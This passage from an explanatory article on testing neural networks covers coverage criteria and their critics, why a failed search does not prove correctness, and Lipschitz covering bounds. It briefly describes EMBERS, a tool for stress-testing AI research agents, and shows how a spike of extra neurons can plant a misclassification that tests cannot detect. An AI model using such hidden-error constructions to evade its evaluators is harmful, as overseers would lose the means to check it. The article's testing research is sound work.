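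People checked a sample of 384 inputs. The rewritten text kept the original request in 93.5% of cases and all the information needed for the answer in 88.8%. One question about the Eurovision Song Contest had lost the year and the scores that made its answer unique. The language model used as the oracle judged the answer correctly in 88.0% of cases. Its errors were split about evenly between missing real failures and reporting false ones.

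Li and colleagues compared EMBERS with two other methods under the same time limit. RobustAlpacaEval, which only paraphrases the question, preserved the meaning more than 99% of the time but found about an eighth as many failures as EMBERS. DR-Arena, which builds new research tasks from live web pages, found about a third as many as EMBERS. However, only 28% of its sampled inputs kept the original meaning, so many of its apparent failures may be correct answers to a different question.

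By design, EMBERS also changes only text that the system receives or writes, so none of its rules imitate unreadable web pages, which caused 11.2% of the failures in the hand-examined runs. The search starts only from seeds that pass three times. For one system, only 90 of 1,266 questions in a hard dataset did, so the search never started from the other 93%.

### The methods compared

| Method | Space searched | Guide | Out of reach |
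|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Small changes to every pixel | Gradient of the loss | Shifts and rotations; isolated errors in the ball |
| Black-box search | The same ball | Output scores | Errors that need more queries than the budget allows |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Chains of random edits | New activations | Combinations the rules forbid; seeds that get no turn |
| Concolic testing | Inputs near an existing test | Unmet coverage requirements | Activation patterns that no requirement targets |
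| Evolutionary search | Settings of a hand-written description | Closeness to misbehaviour, variety | Anything the description can't express |
| Latent-space search | Images a generator can draw | Closeness to a change of label | Things the generator never learned to draw |
| Rewriting text for agents | Questions and search queries | Known kinds of failure, length of the run | Failures outside the rules; errors the judging model passes |

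## Does high coverage show that few errors have been missed?

When a search stops finding errors, testers often point to high coverage as reassurance. The argument has three steps:

1. Errors sit in parts of the network that the tests have not exercised.
2. Coverage measures how much of the network the tests have exercised.
3. Therefore, if coverage is high, few errors are left.

Measuring coverage makes sense for ordinary programs, because a test can't expose a fault on a line that it never runs. Standards for avionics and other critical systems even require tests that satisfy coverage criteria, according to *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues). Still, software engineers disagree about how strong the argument for coverage is. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats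 the link between code coverage and software quality as well established. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that code coverage does not correlate strongly with the ability to detect defects.

For neural networks, the argument fails at the first step. The second step depends on what counts as exercising a network, and researchers have proposed many definitions.

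### Finer ways to count

Neuron coverage records only whether each neuron has exceeded a threshold. Most later criteria require more. Several are based on each neuron's training range, the span between its lowest and highest values on the training data.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divides each training range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that at least one test reaches |
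| Neuron boundary coverage | Gives the share of regions outside the training ranges that tests reach, with one region below and one above for each neuron |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | The same, but only for the regions above |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Gives the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Counts the different combinations of most active neurons, with no percentage |

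*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) added four criteria inspired by MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage). In ordinary software, MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the neural network version, the condition is a neuron and the decision is a neuron in the next layer. One of the four criteria requires two tests between which the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the second neuron switches too.

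Some of these criteria overlap heavily. Yan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. That is unsurprising for ReLU neurons, whose output never falls below 0. If any training image gives such a neuron an output of 0, its range starts at 0 and no test can produce a value below that range.

### Full coverage with the errors still there

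A test set can reach full coverage of the two-input network from the first section on most of these criteria without revealing an error. The network's output should never be negative, and it equals 0.3 minus the activation of a single ReLU neuron, so every error has an activation above 0.3. Suppose the activations on the training data run from 0 to 0.25, and the tester divides this range into five sections.

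| Test $(x_1, x_2)$ | Activation | Output | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0) | 0.02 | 0.28 | The neuron itself; lowest section |
| (0.57, 0) | 0.07 | 0.23 | Second section |
| (0.62, 0) | 0.12 | 0.18 | Third section |
| (0.67, 0) | 0.17 | 0.13 | Fourth section |
| (0.72, 0) | 0.22 | 0.08 | Highest section |
| (0.78, 0) | 0.28 | 0.02 | The region above the training range |

Neuron coverage (with a threshold of 0), k-multisection coverage, strong activation coverage and top-1 coverage are now all 100%. Boundary coverage is 50%, its maximum. All six outputs are acceptable, but the network is wrong on 2% of the input square. The errors along this edge begin just past the last test, at $x_1 = 0.80$.

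The network in this example has only one neuron, and the tests have exercised it thoroughly, so the errors aren't in an unexercised part of the network. A neuron contributes to both right and wrong answers, and whether an answer is right depends on the neuron's exact value and how it combines with the values of other neurons.

Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found the same problem in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier that Pei and colleagues had also tested. Two inputs reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but many more failing inputs were still undiscovered.

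The paper's explanation is that most inputs activate all of LeNet-1's neurons. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of the neurons across LeNet-1 and two related networks. If those inputs had covered all of LeNet-1, the average would have been at least 33.3%. But other experiments also show that high neuron coverage is easy to reach. Sekhon cites one in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the original training images already covered every neuron at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3.

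Sekhon proposed a stricter criterion that looks at triplets of neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and counts how many of their on-off combinations the tests have produced. After 550 guided tests on the three networks, neuron coverage averaged 98.5% and the stricter measure averaged 31%, which leaves more room for improvement. But a low score on the stricter measure may reflect the network more than the tests. On LeNet-1, for example, it reached only about 11.6%, because the tests usually switched on every neuron and so rarely produced the other combinations.

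### Errors that add no coverage

Finer coverage criteria divide a network's possible activations into many small cells, and a cell is covered once one test input falls in it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that cells mix inputs the network gets right with inputs it gets wrong. In their preliminary exploration, adversarial inputs were spread throughout the cells, while natural inputs were very sparse. A natural image that passes therefore gives little assurance about other inputs in the same cell.

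Several earlier tools found many errors while raising coverage, but they were also searching for inputs that would fool the network. Li and colleagues think this search explains the tools' success better than coverage does, although the developers attributed that success partly to coverage.

Yan and colleagues modified a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while searching for adversarial inputs. It still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight networks they tested, which classified digits, house numbers or small photographs. If errors lay mainly in unexercised parts of a network, this restriction should have made them much harder to find.

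Yan and colleagues also added adversarial inputs from PGD to a test set, ten at a time, and tracked its coverage. Most measures rose quickly and then levelled off, although the researchers were still adding errors at the same rate. The count of top-k patterns kept rising, but it rose almost as fast when they added the unaltered seeds instead. They conclude that this measure is nearly equivalent to counting the inputs.

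In another comparison, they generated 1,000 images per network with DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer described earlier, and another 1,000 with PGD. Depending on the network, 61.7% to 94.4% of DeepHunter's images caused errors, compared with 88.7% to 100% of PGD's. PGD's images caused errors more often on seven of the eight networks, with far smaller pixel changes. However, the two tools don't search the same space, because DeepHunter can also rotate or shift an image.

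### What happens when a search pursues coverage

A correlation between coverage and errors can also be misleading. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that earlier experiments did not account for the size of the test sets. If a network fails on 2% of inputs, 100 random tests will find about two errors and 1,000 will find about twenty. The larger set will usually have higher coverage too, so coverage and errors will rise together even if higher coverage does not help to find errors.

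Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every test set 100 images. They built 2,095 sets for eight networks, which classified digits or photographs or steered a car, and used two attacks, PGD and C&W. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack. For C&W, the search then looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$c \cdot L\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) + \lVert\delta\rVert + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

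The first part pushes the network $h$ away from the correct label $y$, and the second keeps the change small. The last part, which is new, measures how far the activations in each layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons in the layer are equally active. Minimising it increases the activation of less active neurons. A larger $\lambda$ gives coverage more weight relative to finding errors.

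With $\lambda = 0$, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average. The rate fell to 53% at $\lambda = 1$ and to 35% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. Pursuing coverage can therefore make attacks less successful, but some of the fall is expected because any added goal competes with the attack.

Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations came from the same network and attack, and were 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. For that same pair, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.04 at a threshold of 0.75. A tester could therefore conclude that coverage helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the threshold.

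The images also became less natural. By a standard measure of image similarity, a test set with 33% coverage was about 29 times further from the original photographs than one with 29% coverage. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 linked higher coverage to less natural inputs, and only one strongly supported the idea that coverage makes inputs more natural.

Another experiment shows how a search can raise coverage without testing more kinds of behaviour. The team altered 30 images of each digit to increase coverage by about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more of this network's neurons than other digits do, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the images look more like an 8 to the network.

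Harel-Canada and colleagues also argue against maximising neuron coverage. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single picture with both covers both neurons. Adding a picture of a stop sign on an empty road would then not raise the coverage of these neurons, so a search for coverage may never try it. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ combinations of on and off, but one input that switches every neuron on gives 100% coverage.

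### Coverage, retraining and robustness

Researchers have also studied whether coverage correlates with robustness. The idea comes from ordinary software, where better tests reveal more bugs, which programmers then fix. With neural networks, developers instead retrain the network on the failing inputs.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and made three retrained versions of each, using adversarial inputs from a different attack for each version. For all 100 networks, they compared coverage with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an image that could cause an error, so a higher score means a more robust network.

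Kendall's rank correlation between neuron coverage and this robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29. This measure compares the networks two at a time. Leaving ties aside, a value of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was the more robust one in about 36% of pairs, and a value of −0.16 means that it was in 42%.

This result is weaker evidence about missed errors than it may seem, because Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same standard test images for every network trained on a given dataset. The differences in coverage therefore came from the networks, and a network is not better tested just because more of its neurons respond to the same images. Dong and colleagues also compared how coverage and robustness changed after retraining. Larger gains in coverage did not accompany larger gains in robustness for any criterion, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 they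 accompanied smaller gains.

Yan and colleagues added 2,500 adversarial images to a network's training data in ten steps, choosing the images that raised coverage most, and retrained the network at each step. Coverage rose, but none of their eleven measures of robustness improved steadily. Some coverage measures started above 98%, though, so they had little room to rise.

Retraining with DeepHunter's images mostly helped against more images from DeepHunter. Under a PGD attack, seven of the eight retrained networks still had an accuracy of 1.1% or less, and the eighth had failed to train properly. Retraining with PGD raised accuracy under that attack to between 9.6% and 50.6%, but did not reliably help against DeepHunter.

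*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated this work, extending it to nine networks and adding a dataset of larger satellite images. Its most useful addition is a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues divided altered images that a network misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that did not, then retrained networks on each kind. If coverage identified the more valuable failures, retraining on the images that raised it should have produced better networks.

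Failing images that raised coverage showed no clear advantage over those that did not on any of the eleven measures of quality, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that the two kinds of image are equally useful, and a larger experiment might find a small advantage. But a tester who already has a failing input seems to learn little about its value from whether it raised coverage.

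All of these retraining studies test more than the original argument, since retraining might fail to make a network more robust even if coverage were an excellent guide to the errors that tests had missed. Dong and colleagues suggest that this could happen because a retrained network can differ a great deal from the original, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug usually leaves the rest of the program alone. The studies are therefore strong evidence against using coverage to choose retraining data, but weaker evidence against using it to judge a test set. The strongest evidence against that second use is still the attack that found errors while barely changing coverage.

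### Coverage as a source of variety

Defenders of coverage can accept much of this evidence and still value coverage because it may stop a search from finding the same fault repeatedly. Pei and colleagues included it in DeepXplore for this reason.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that coverage-guided fuzzing can find errors that gradient methods miss. Gradient methods produced more failures than the fuzzer DeepHunter, but networks retrained with gradient methods did worse on DeepHunter's images than the original networks had. DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which the gradient methods cannot, so the team also tested a version that could only change pixel values, for example through contrast or noise. Retraining with gradient methods was no better at repairing the failures that this version found, so the fuzzer's advantage does not seem to depend on rotation or blur.

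Whether coverage caused this result is less clear, because the replication did not include a fuzzer that made the same edits but ignored coverage. In the DeepHunter experiment described earlier, which did include that comparison, coverage guidance helped, but a better rule for choosing the next input helped much more. In *FuzzInsight*, the choice among seven coverage measures hardly affected how many seeds led to an error. A fuzzer may be able to keep making progress with any reasonable measure of novelty.

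Harel-Canada and colleagues object to making neuron coverage the sole objective of a search. They recommend that the search also consider how natural its inputs are and how varied the network's answers are. Chen and colleagues found that structural criteria complement criteria such as surprise coverage, which compare tests with the training data.

Another possible reply is that the early criteria were crude and a better one could still work. The two-input network gives this some support. A rule in the style of MC/DC might require two tests that differ both in whether the neuron is on and in the sign of the output. Any pair that satisfied it would include an error. But the rule works there because the property is about the sign of the output. For a property such as "this picture should keep its label", it is much harder to know which internal changes to require.

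### Neural Coverage and its critics

The best-known attempt at a better criterion is Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail and argue that it isn't really a coverage criterion. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped create surprise adequacy, a competing approach.

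Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion. It should describe neurons' outputs as continuous values, account for correlations between neurons, and reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed and where they are dense. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run efficiently on modern hardware, and update with little computation as new tests arrive, and it should need no settings chosen by hand. Neuron coverage fails several of these requirements, most obviously the last, because someone has to choose its threshold.

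Neural Coverage replaces the threshold with a measure of spread. For one neuron it is the variance of the outputs across the tests. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it is

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

Here $\varsigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, which is large when their outputs rise and fall together. When $i = j$, it is the neuron's variance. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

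The trouble is that spread can shrink when tests are added. Suppose two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is $(100 + 100)/2 = 100$. If the tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, it becomes

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

The larger test set contains every input in the smaller one, so it finds at least as many errors, but its score is more than a third lower.

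Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. This rule would discard the new tests in the example and keep the score at 100. But if the same four tests are added in the opposite order, +5 and −5 come first and give a score of 25. The tests with +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5, so all four are kept. The final score therefore depends on the order of the tests.

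Kim and colleagues measured this effect on real networks by shuffling standard test sets 20 times and recalculating the score for three networks on each of two datasets. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet. The effect is much smaller than in the example, but a tester who saw coverage rise by 5% on ImageNet could not be sure that better tests were the reason.

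Adding up covariances also hides differences between test sets. Kim and colleagues compare two patterns in a layer of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first, the middle neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, which don't vary together. In the second, the outer two have a covariance of 2, and the middle neuron varies with neither. The formula adds the variances and counts each covariance twice, so the sum is 16 in both cases and Neural Coverage gives both patterns the same score, 16/9. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, the table of all these values. The determinant is 56 for the first pattern and 48 for the second. They acknowledge, however, that this change would leave the main problems unsolved. They also found that a network's last layer contributed over 89% of the total score in every case, so the other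 layers had little effect on it.

The critique objects less to using Neural Coverage to guide the mutation of inputs, as Yuan and colleagues had also done, and calls their experiment well designed. A fuzzer needs only a score that tends to favour inputs that produce new behaviour, so an imperfect one may be good enough. Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage of networks is not directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and advise developers to make the score as high as they can.

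### When can testing stop?

That advice doesn't specify how much coverage is enough. Neural Coverage has no upper limit, so no value shows that testing is complete. The number of top-k patterns has the same drawback in practice, because it keeps growing as long as testers add new inputs.

Reaching 100% on a coverage criterion is not a reliable sign that testing can stop. A search can reach 100% far too early, as it did after two inputs on LeNet-1, and sometimes 100% is impossible to reach. If a search is stuck at 60%, the figure alone doesn't show whether no input can satisfy the remaining targets or the search was too weak to reach them. Kim and colleagues note that full coverage is impractical even for ordinary software. But a programmer can usually read an unexecuted line of code and judge whether it matters, while nobody can tell from an unvisited section of a neuron's range what kind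 of picture is missing.

Choosing a lower target, such as 90%, doesn't help, because none of these studies shows how many errors typically remain at that level. The number would probably differ between networks, since even the direction of the correlations changed with the threshold and the network design.

Coverage is more useful for finding gaps. If the training images activate a group of neurons across their full range but the tests reach only the lower half, the tests probably lack something the training data contained, and it is worth finding out what. Coverage can also help compare two test sets of the same size on the same network, as long as the tester treats it as a measure of variety. In either case, a coverage figure means little without the criterion, its settings and the number of tests.

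Kim and colleagues propose a better way to evaluate future coverage criteria. A researcher would build a series of test sets, each containing the one before, and check how coverage rises as the sets reveal more faults. No complete collection of real faults exists, so the researcher could plant some, for example by training networks with deliberate mistakes in their code or settings. In a small trial with 101 such networks, the standard CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44 and a slightly altered version exposed 46. Such experiments could show how much coverage it takes to find most planted faults. A tester who stopped at that level would still have to assume that the network's real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones.

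## Why does a failed search not show that there is no counterexample?

A search runs the network on finitely many inputs. The statement "there is no counterexample" is about every input in the set $X$, including all those that the search never tried. To get from one to the other, a tester needs a further premise:

1. If $X$ contained a counterexample, this search would have found one.
2. The search found none.
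3. Therefore, $X$ contains no counterexample.

The argument is valid, but the search establishes only the second premise. The first is a claim about how this search behaves on this network, and the tester has to support it by other means. High coverage was one attempt to provide that support. The first premise isn't needed when the search finds a counterexample.

Software testers know this point from Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in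 its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

Dijkstra was writing about tests that treat a mechanism as a black box. He concluded that the only hope of a convincing demonstration was to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) make the same point about neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They write that searches guided by gradients or evolution may find adversarial inputs efficiently, but a failed search gives no guarantee, or even a definite level of confidence, that none exist. They also state the missing premise for a gradient search of their own, which looks for a pair of inputs that meets a coverage requirement. The search works if a suitable partner for one of the given inputs lies along the direction the search follows.

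### An error one millionth wide

A network with one input and three hidden neurons is enough to defeat several kinds of search. With $R$ for the ReLU function, $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0.000001$, let

$$f(x) = \frac{R(x-a) - 2R(x-a-w) + R(x-a-2w)}{w}$$

for inputs between 0 and 1, and count any output above 0.5 as an error.

| $x$ | Activations of the three neurons | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0; 0; 0 | 0 |
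| 0.5000005 | 0.0000005; 0; 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.500001 | 0.000001; 0; 0 | 1 |
| 0.5000015 | 0.0000015; 0.0000005; 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5; 0.499999; 0.499998 | 0 |

The output is 0 everywhere except on a spike between 0.5 and 0.500002. The errors fill the middle half of the spike, a strip one millionth wide.

A random test hits this strip with a probability of one in a million, so a million tests all miss it with probability

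$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

About 4.6 million tests would reduce the chance of missing the strip to 1%, but only someone who already knew the strip's width could calculate that number. If the strip were ten times narrower, a million tests would miss it 90% of the time.

Gradient ascent does not move from a start outside the spike, because the slope there is exactly 0. A start inside the spike may also fail. With the steps of 0.05 from the first section's example, a search that begins at 0.5000003 jumps to 0.5500003 and gets stuck there. If the steps are much smaller than the spike, the search climbs to an error from any start inside it. But this only doubles the size of the region that a random start must land in, from one millionth to two millionths, and a million random starts would still all miss it 14% of the time.

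A test set can reach full coverage and still miss the error. The single test $x = 1$ activates all three neurons, which is 100% neuron coverage, and the network outputs 0. Sun and colleagues describe a much stricter criterion, safety coverage, which requires a test for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. They consider it intractable for real networks, but this one has only four patterns. The tests 0.2, 0.5000002, 0.5000018 and 0.8 cover all four, but their outputs are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so they also miss the error.

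The strip is extremely narrow, but with more inputs a region can be wide in every direction and still be hard to hit. A box that spans 98% of the range of each of the 784 pixels in a digit image contains only $0.98^{784}$ of all possible images, or about one in 7.6 million, so a million random images would all miss it 88% of the time.

A similar spike also fits into any digit classifier. Suppose that a search has tried some 8-bit images, whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255, and has found no error. Choose any image $c$ that it has not tried, and calculate

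$$s(x) = R\Big(1 - 510\sum_{i=1}^{784}\big(R(x_i - c_i) + R(c_i - x_i)\big)\Big)$$

The sum is the total difference between the pixels of $x$ and $c$, so $s$ is 1 at $c$ and 0 at every other 8-bit image. Computing $s$ takes 1,569 extra neurons. Adding a large multiple of $s$ to the score of a wrong class makes the network mislabel $c$ but changes nothing that the search has measured, including the gradients. The search therefore gives the same results for the original and altered networks, so the tester cannot tell from those results which network they have.

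The construction shows that test results alone never rule out hidden errors. Such errors may still be uncommon, because training is unlikely to produce a spike like this by accident.

### When passing tests would be a proof

Can tests ever prove that a program is correct? Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that they can, if the tester selects them by a rule that meets two conditions. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets the conditions out in symbols. Let $C(T)$ mean that the test set $T$ satisfies the rule, $\mathrm{pass}(T)$ that the program handles every input in $T$ correctly, and $\mathrm{ok}(d)$ that it handles the input $d$ correctly. The rule is reliable if all test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict:

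$$\forall T_1, T_2:\; C(T_1) \wedge C(T_2) \Rightarrow \big(\mathrm{pass}(T_1) \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{pass}(T_2)\big)$$

It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the rule fails:

$$\forall d:\; \neg\,\mathrm{ok}(d) \Rightarrow \exists T:\; C(T) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{pass}(T)$$

(Bougé's printed formula has "or" in place of the last "and", which must be a slip.)

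To prove this, suppose that a rule is both reliable and valid, and that one test set satisfying it passes. Every other set that satisfies the rule also passes, because the rule is reliable. If the program had an error, at least one of those sets would fail, because the rule is valid. None of them fails, so the program has no error.

Three rules for testing the spike network show how the conditions come apart:

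| Rule for the test set | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron is active for at least one test | No: the set {1} passes, and {1, 0.500001} fails | Yes |
| There is one test, and it activates all three neurons | Yes: every such set passes | No: none of them reveals the error |
| No gap between tests, or at either end, exceeds 0.0000005 | Yes: every such set fails | Yes |

*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) cites a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand that every rule is either reliable or valid for any given program. The rule is valid if some test set that satisfies it fails, and reliable if all such sets pass. Meeting both conditions is harder, and the paper also cites Howden, who showed in 1976 that no computable rule does so for programs in general. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the practical value of their theorem depends on being able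 to show that a test is reliable, and gave examples in which testing every statement or every path was not enough.

A ReLU network is simpler than programs in general, and the spike network needs only five tests: 0, 0.5, 0.500001, 0.500002 and 1. The graph of $f$ is a straight line between neighbouring points on this list, so its highest value must occur at one of them. But the tester has to read the network's constants to choose these inputs, and needs the argument about straight lines to trust the result. Bougé describes this kind of testing as a special case of proof, in which one part shows that the rule for choosing tests is good enough and another runs the tests. Larger networks can have so many straight pieces that listing all their corners soon becomes impractical.

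Testers often rely on what Bougé calls a uniformity hypothesis. They divide the inputs into groups and assume that if the program handles one member of a group correctly, it handles them all correctly. Someone who tests a driving network on a few foggy pictures and concludes that it copes with fog is making this assumption. The assumption can fail even when inputs are grouped by activation pattern, which seems a natural choice. In the spike network, 0.5000002 and 0.5000009 produce the same pattern, but the outputs are 0.2 and 0.9. A single pair like this refutes a uniformity hypothesis, but passing tests cannot establish one because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

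### Six causes of a miss

When a search reports nothing although the network has an error that matters, the cause is usually one of six. Each of them can hide the error in the spike network:

| Cause | How it could happen here | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The input lies outside the searched space | The search tries only multiples of 0.001, and none of them falls inside the spike | A finer or wider space |
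| The budget runs out | A million random tests all miss the strip | More tests |
| The guide misleads | Gradient ascent starts at 0.4 and never moves | Other starts, or a guide that doesn't use gradients |
| The oracle accepts the error | The search tries 0.500001, but the oracle flags only outputs above 1 | A stricter or different oracle |
| The property is the wrong one | The tester checks that the output is never negative, which is true | A better statement of what the network should do |
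| The tested system differs from the deployed one | The tester runs a copy with rounded constants | Tests on the deployed version |

The last case can happen when developers compress a network. If they store the thresholds 0.5, 0.500001 and 0.500002 as 16-bit numbers, all three become 0.5, because the next larger number in that format is about 0.50049. The three neurons then always have equal activations, which cancel in the formula, so the copy outputs 0 for every input. Tests of the copy would correctly find no errors, even though the original has one.

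Running the same search for longer directly fixes the problem only when the budget was too small, as may have been the case for some of DeepXplore's searches that timed out after 1,000 steps. When the signal guiding the search is misleading, more time helps if the search tries new starting points, but not if it keeps following the same gradient. Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients fail to lead a search to counterexamples that exist, and they have observed it in real networks as well as in toy examples.

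An oracle can also accept the error. DeepXplore's oracle accepts an error that all the networks share, and DeepTest's accepts one within its tolerance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a similar compromise. They write that a network would ideally label every possible image as a person with perfect perception would, but nobody can check that, so their oracle passes an image if it is close to a correctly labelled one and gets the same label. If a small change turns a 4 into a 9 and the network still answers "4", the image passes. A tester can at least check for gross faults of this kind by giving the oracle an input that is known to be wrong.

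If the stated property is wrong, or the system in use differs from the tested network, the search may find no counterexample because the tested network has none for that property. Strictly speaking, that result isn't a false negative. A better search would not fix either problem, and nor would a proof. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly argues that a proof about an ordinary program is final for the properties it covers, but does not cover the compiler, the machine or anything the specification leaves out, such as speed.

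### Can smoothness fill the gap?

The best objection to this argument is that networks are not arbitrary functions. If a network's output cannot change much over a short distance, testing one input also limits what the output can be at nearby inputs, and finitely many tests might cover every input. In that case, a failed search could show that there is no counterexample.

To make this exact, let $g(x)$ be a score that is above a threshold $\tau$ whenever $x$ is an error. Suppose that for some number $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $y$,

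$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L \cdot \max_i |x_i - y_i|$$

Mathematicians call $g$ Lipschitz continuous and $L$ a Lipschitz constant. It limits how steeply the score can rise when the inputs change. If a test at $x_k$ gives a score at least $m$ below the threshold, then at a distance of $r$ or less the score satisfies

$$g(x) \le g(x_k) + Lr \le \tau - m + Lr$$

This is no higher than $\tau$ as long as $r \le m/L$, so the test clears every input within that distance. With $n$ inputs that each run from 0 to 1, the tester can cut each axis into $p$ equal parts and put one test in the middle of every resulting cell. No point is then further than $1/(2p)$ from a test. If every test has a margin of at least $m$, it is enough that

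$$p \ge \frac{L}{2m}, \qquad \text{which takes } p^n \text{ tests.}$$

The spike network's output never changes faster than a million per unit, so $L = 1{,}000{,}000$. Most tests give 0, a margin of 0.5, so $p$ has to be a million. A million evenly spaced tests settle whether there is an error, whereas a million random ones often miss it. Of the evenly spaced ones, 999,998 give 0 and rule out an error in their cells. The other two, at 0.5000005 and 0.5000015, give exactly 0.5. An output of 0.5 isn't an error, but it leaves no margin, so the tester has to look more closely at those two neighbouring cells. One more test at their border, 0.500001, finds the error.

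Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for images. They measure distance by the total change over all pixels, and show that the grid spacing must be at most $2\ell/\hbar$, where $\hbar$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\ell$ corresponds to the margin. For the one-dimensional spike network, this again gives a spacing of one millionth. The number of grid points rises with the Lipschitz constant, and rises very steeply when there are many inputs. A related paper, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), describes the number of grid points as inversely proportional to the constant, but it is the spacing that has this relationship.

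| Inputs | Points per axis | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 100 | $10^{10}$ |
| 784 | 2 | about $10^{236}$ |

The covering argument is practical for a small controller, which might have five inputs, because $10^{10}$ tests take less than three hours at a million runs per second. With 784 pixels, it is infeasible even at two points per axis, and with a margin of 0.5, two points are enough only if $L$ is 2 or less. Image classifiers usually have a larger $L$. Even a single weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.1, has an $L$ of about 78.

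Choosing tests more cleverly does not, in general, greatly reduce the number needed. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves that no method does better than an even grid in the worst case. If an opponent answers every query with 0 and the search stops after fewer than $p^n$ queries, at least one of the $p^n$ cells contains no test. The opponent can then produce a function that is 0 at every tested point and rises to $L/(2p)$ in the middle of the empty cell without breaking the limit on steepness. Basing each query on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is the same. Gradients do not help either, since they can also be 0 at every tested point. The spike network is this function with $L = 1{,}000{,}000$ and 500,000 cells.

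### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The covering argument also needs a value for $L$, which the tester cannot get from tests. Ten evenly spaced tests of the spike network all give 0. If $L$ were 10, these results would prove that there is no error. The results are the same when $L$ is a million, but then they prove almost nothing. Estimating $L$ from the tests is circular, because whenever they all miss the spike, every slope the tester measures is 0.

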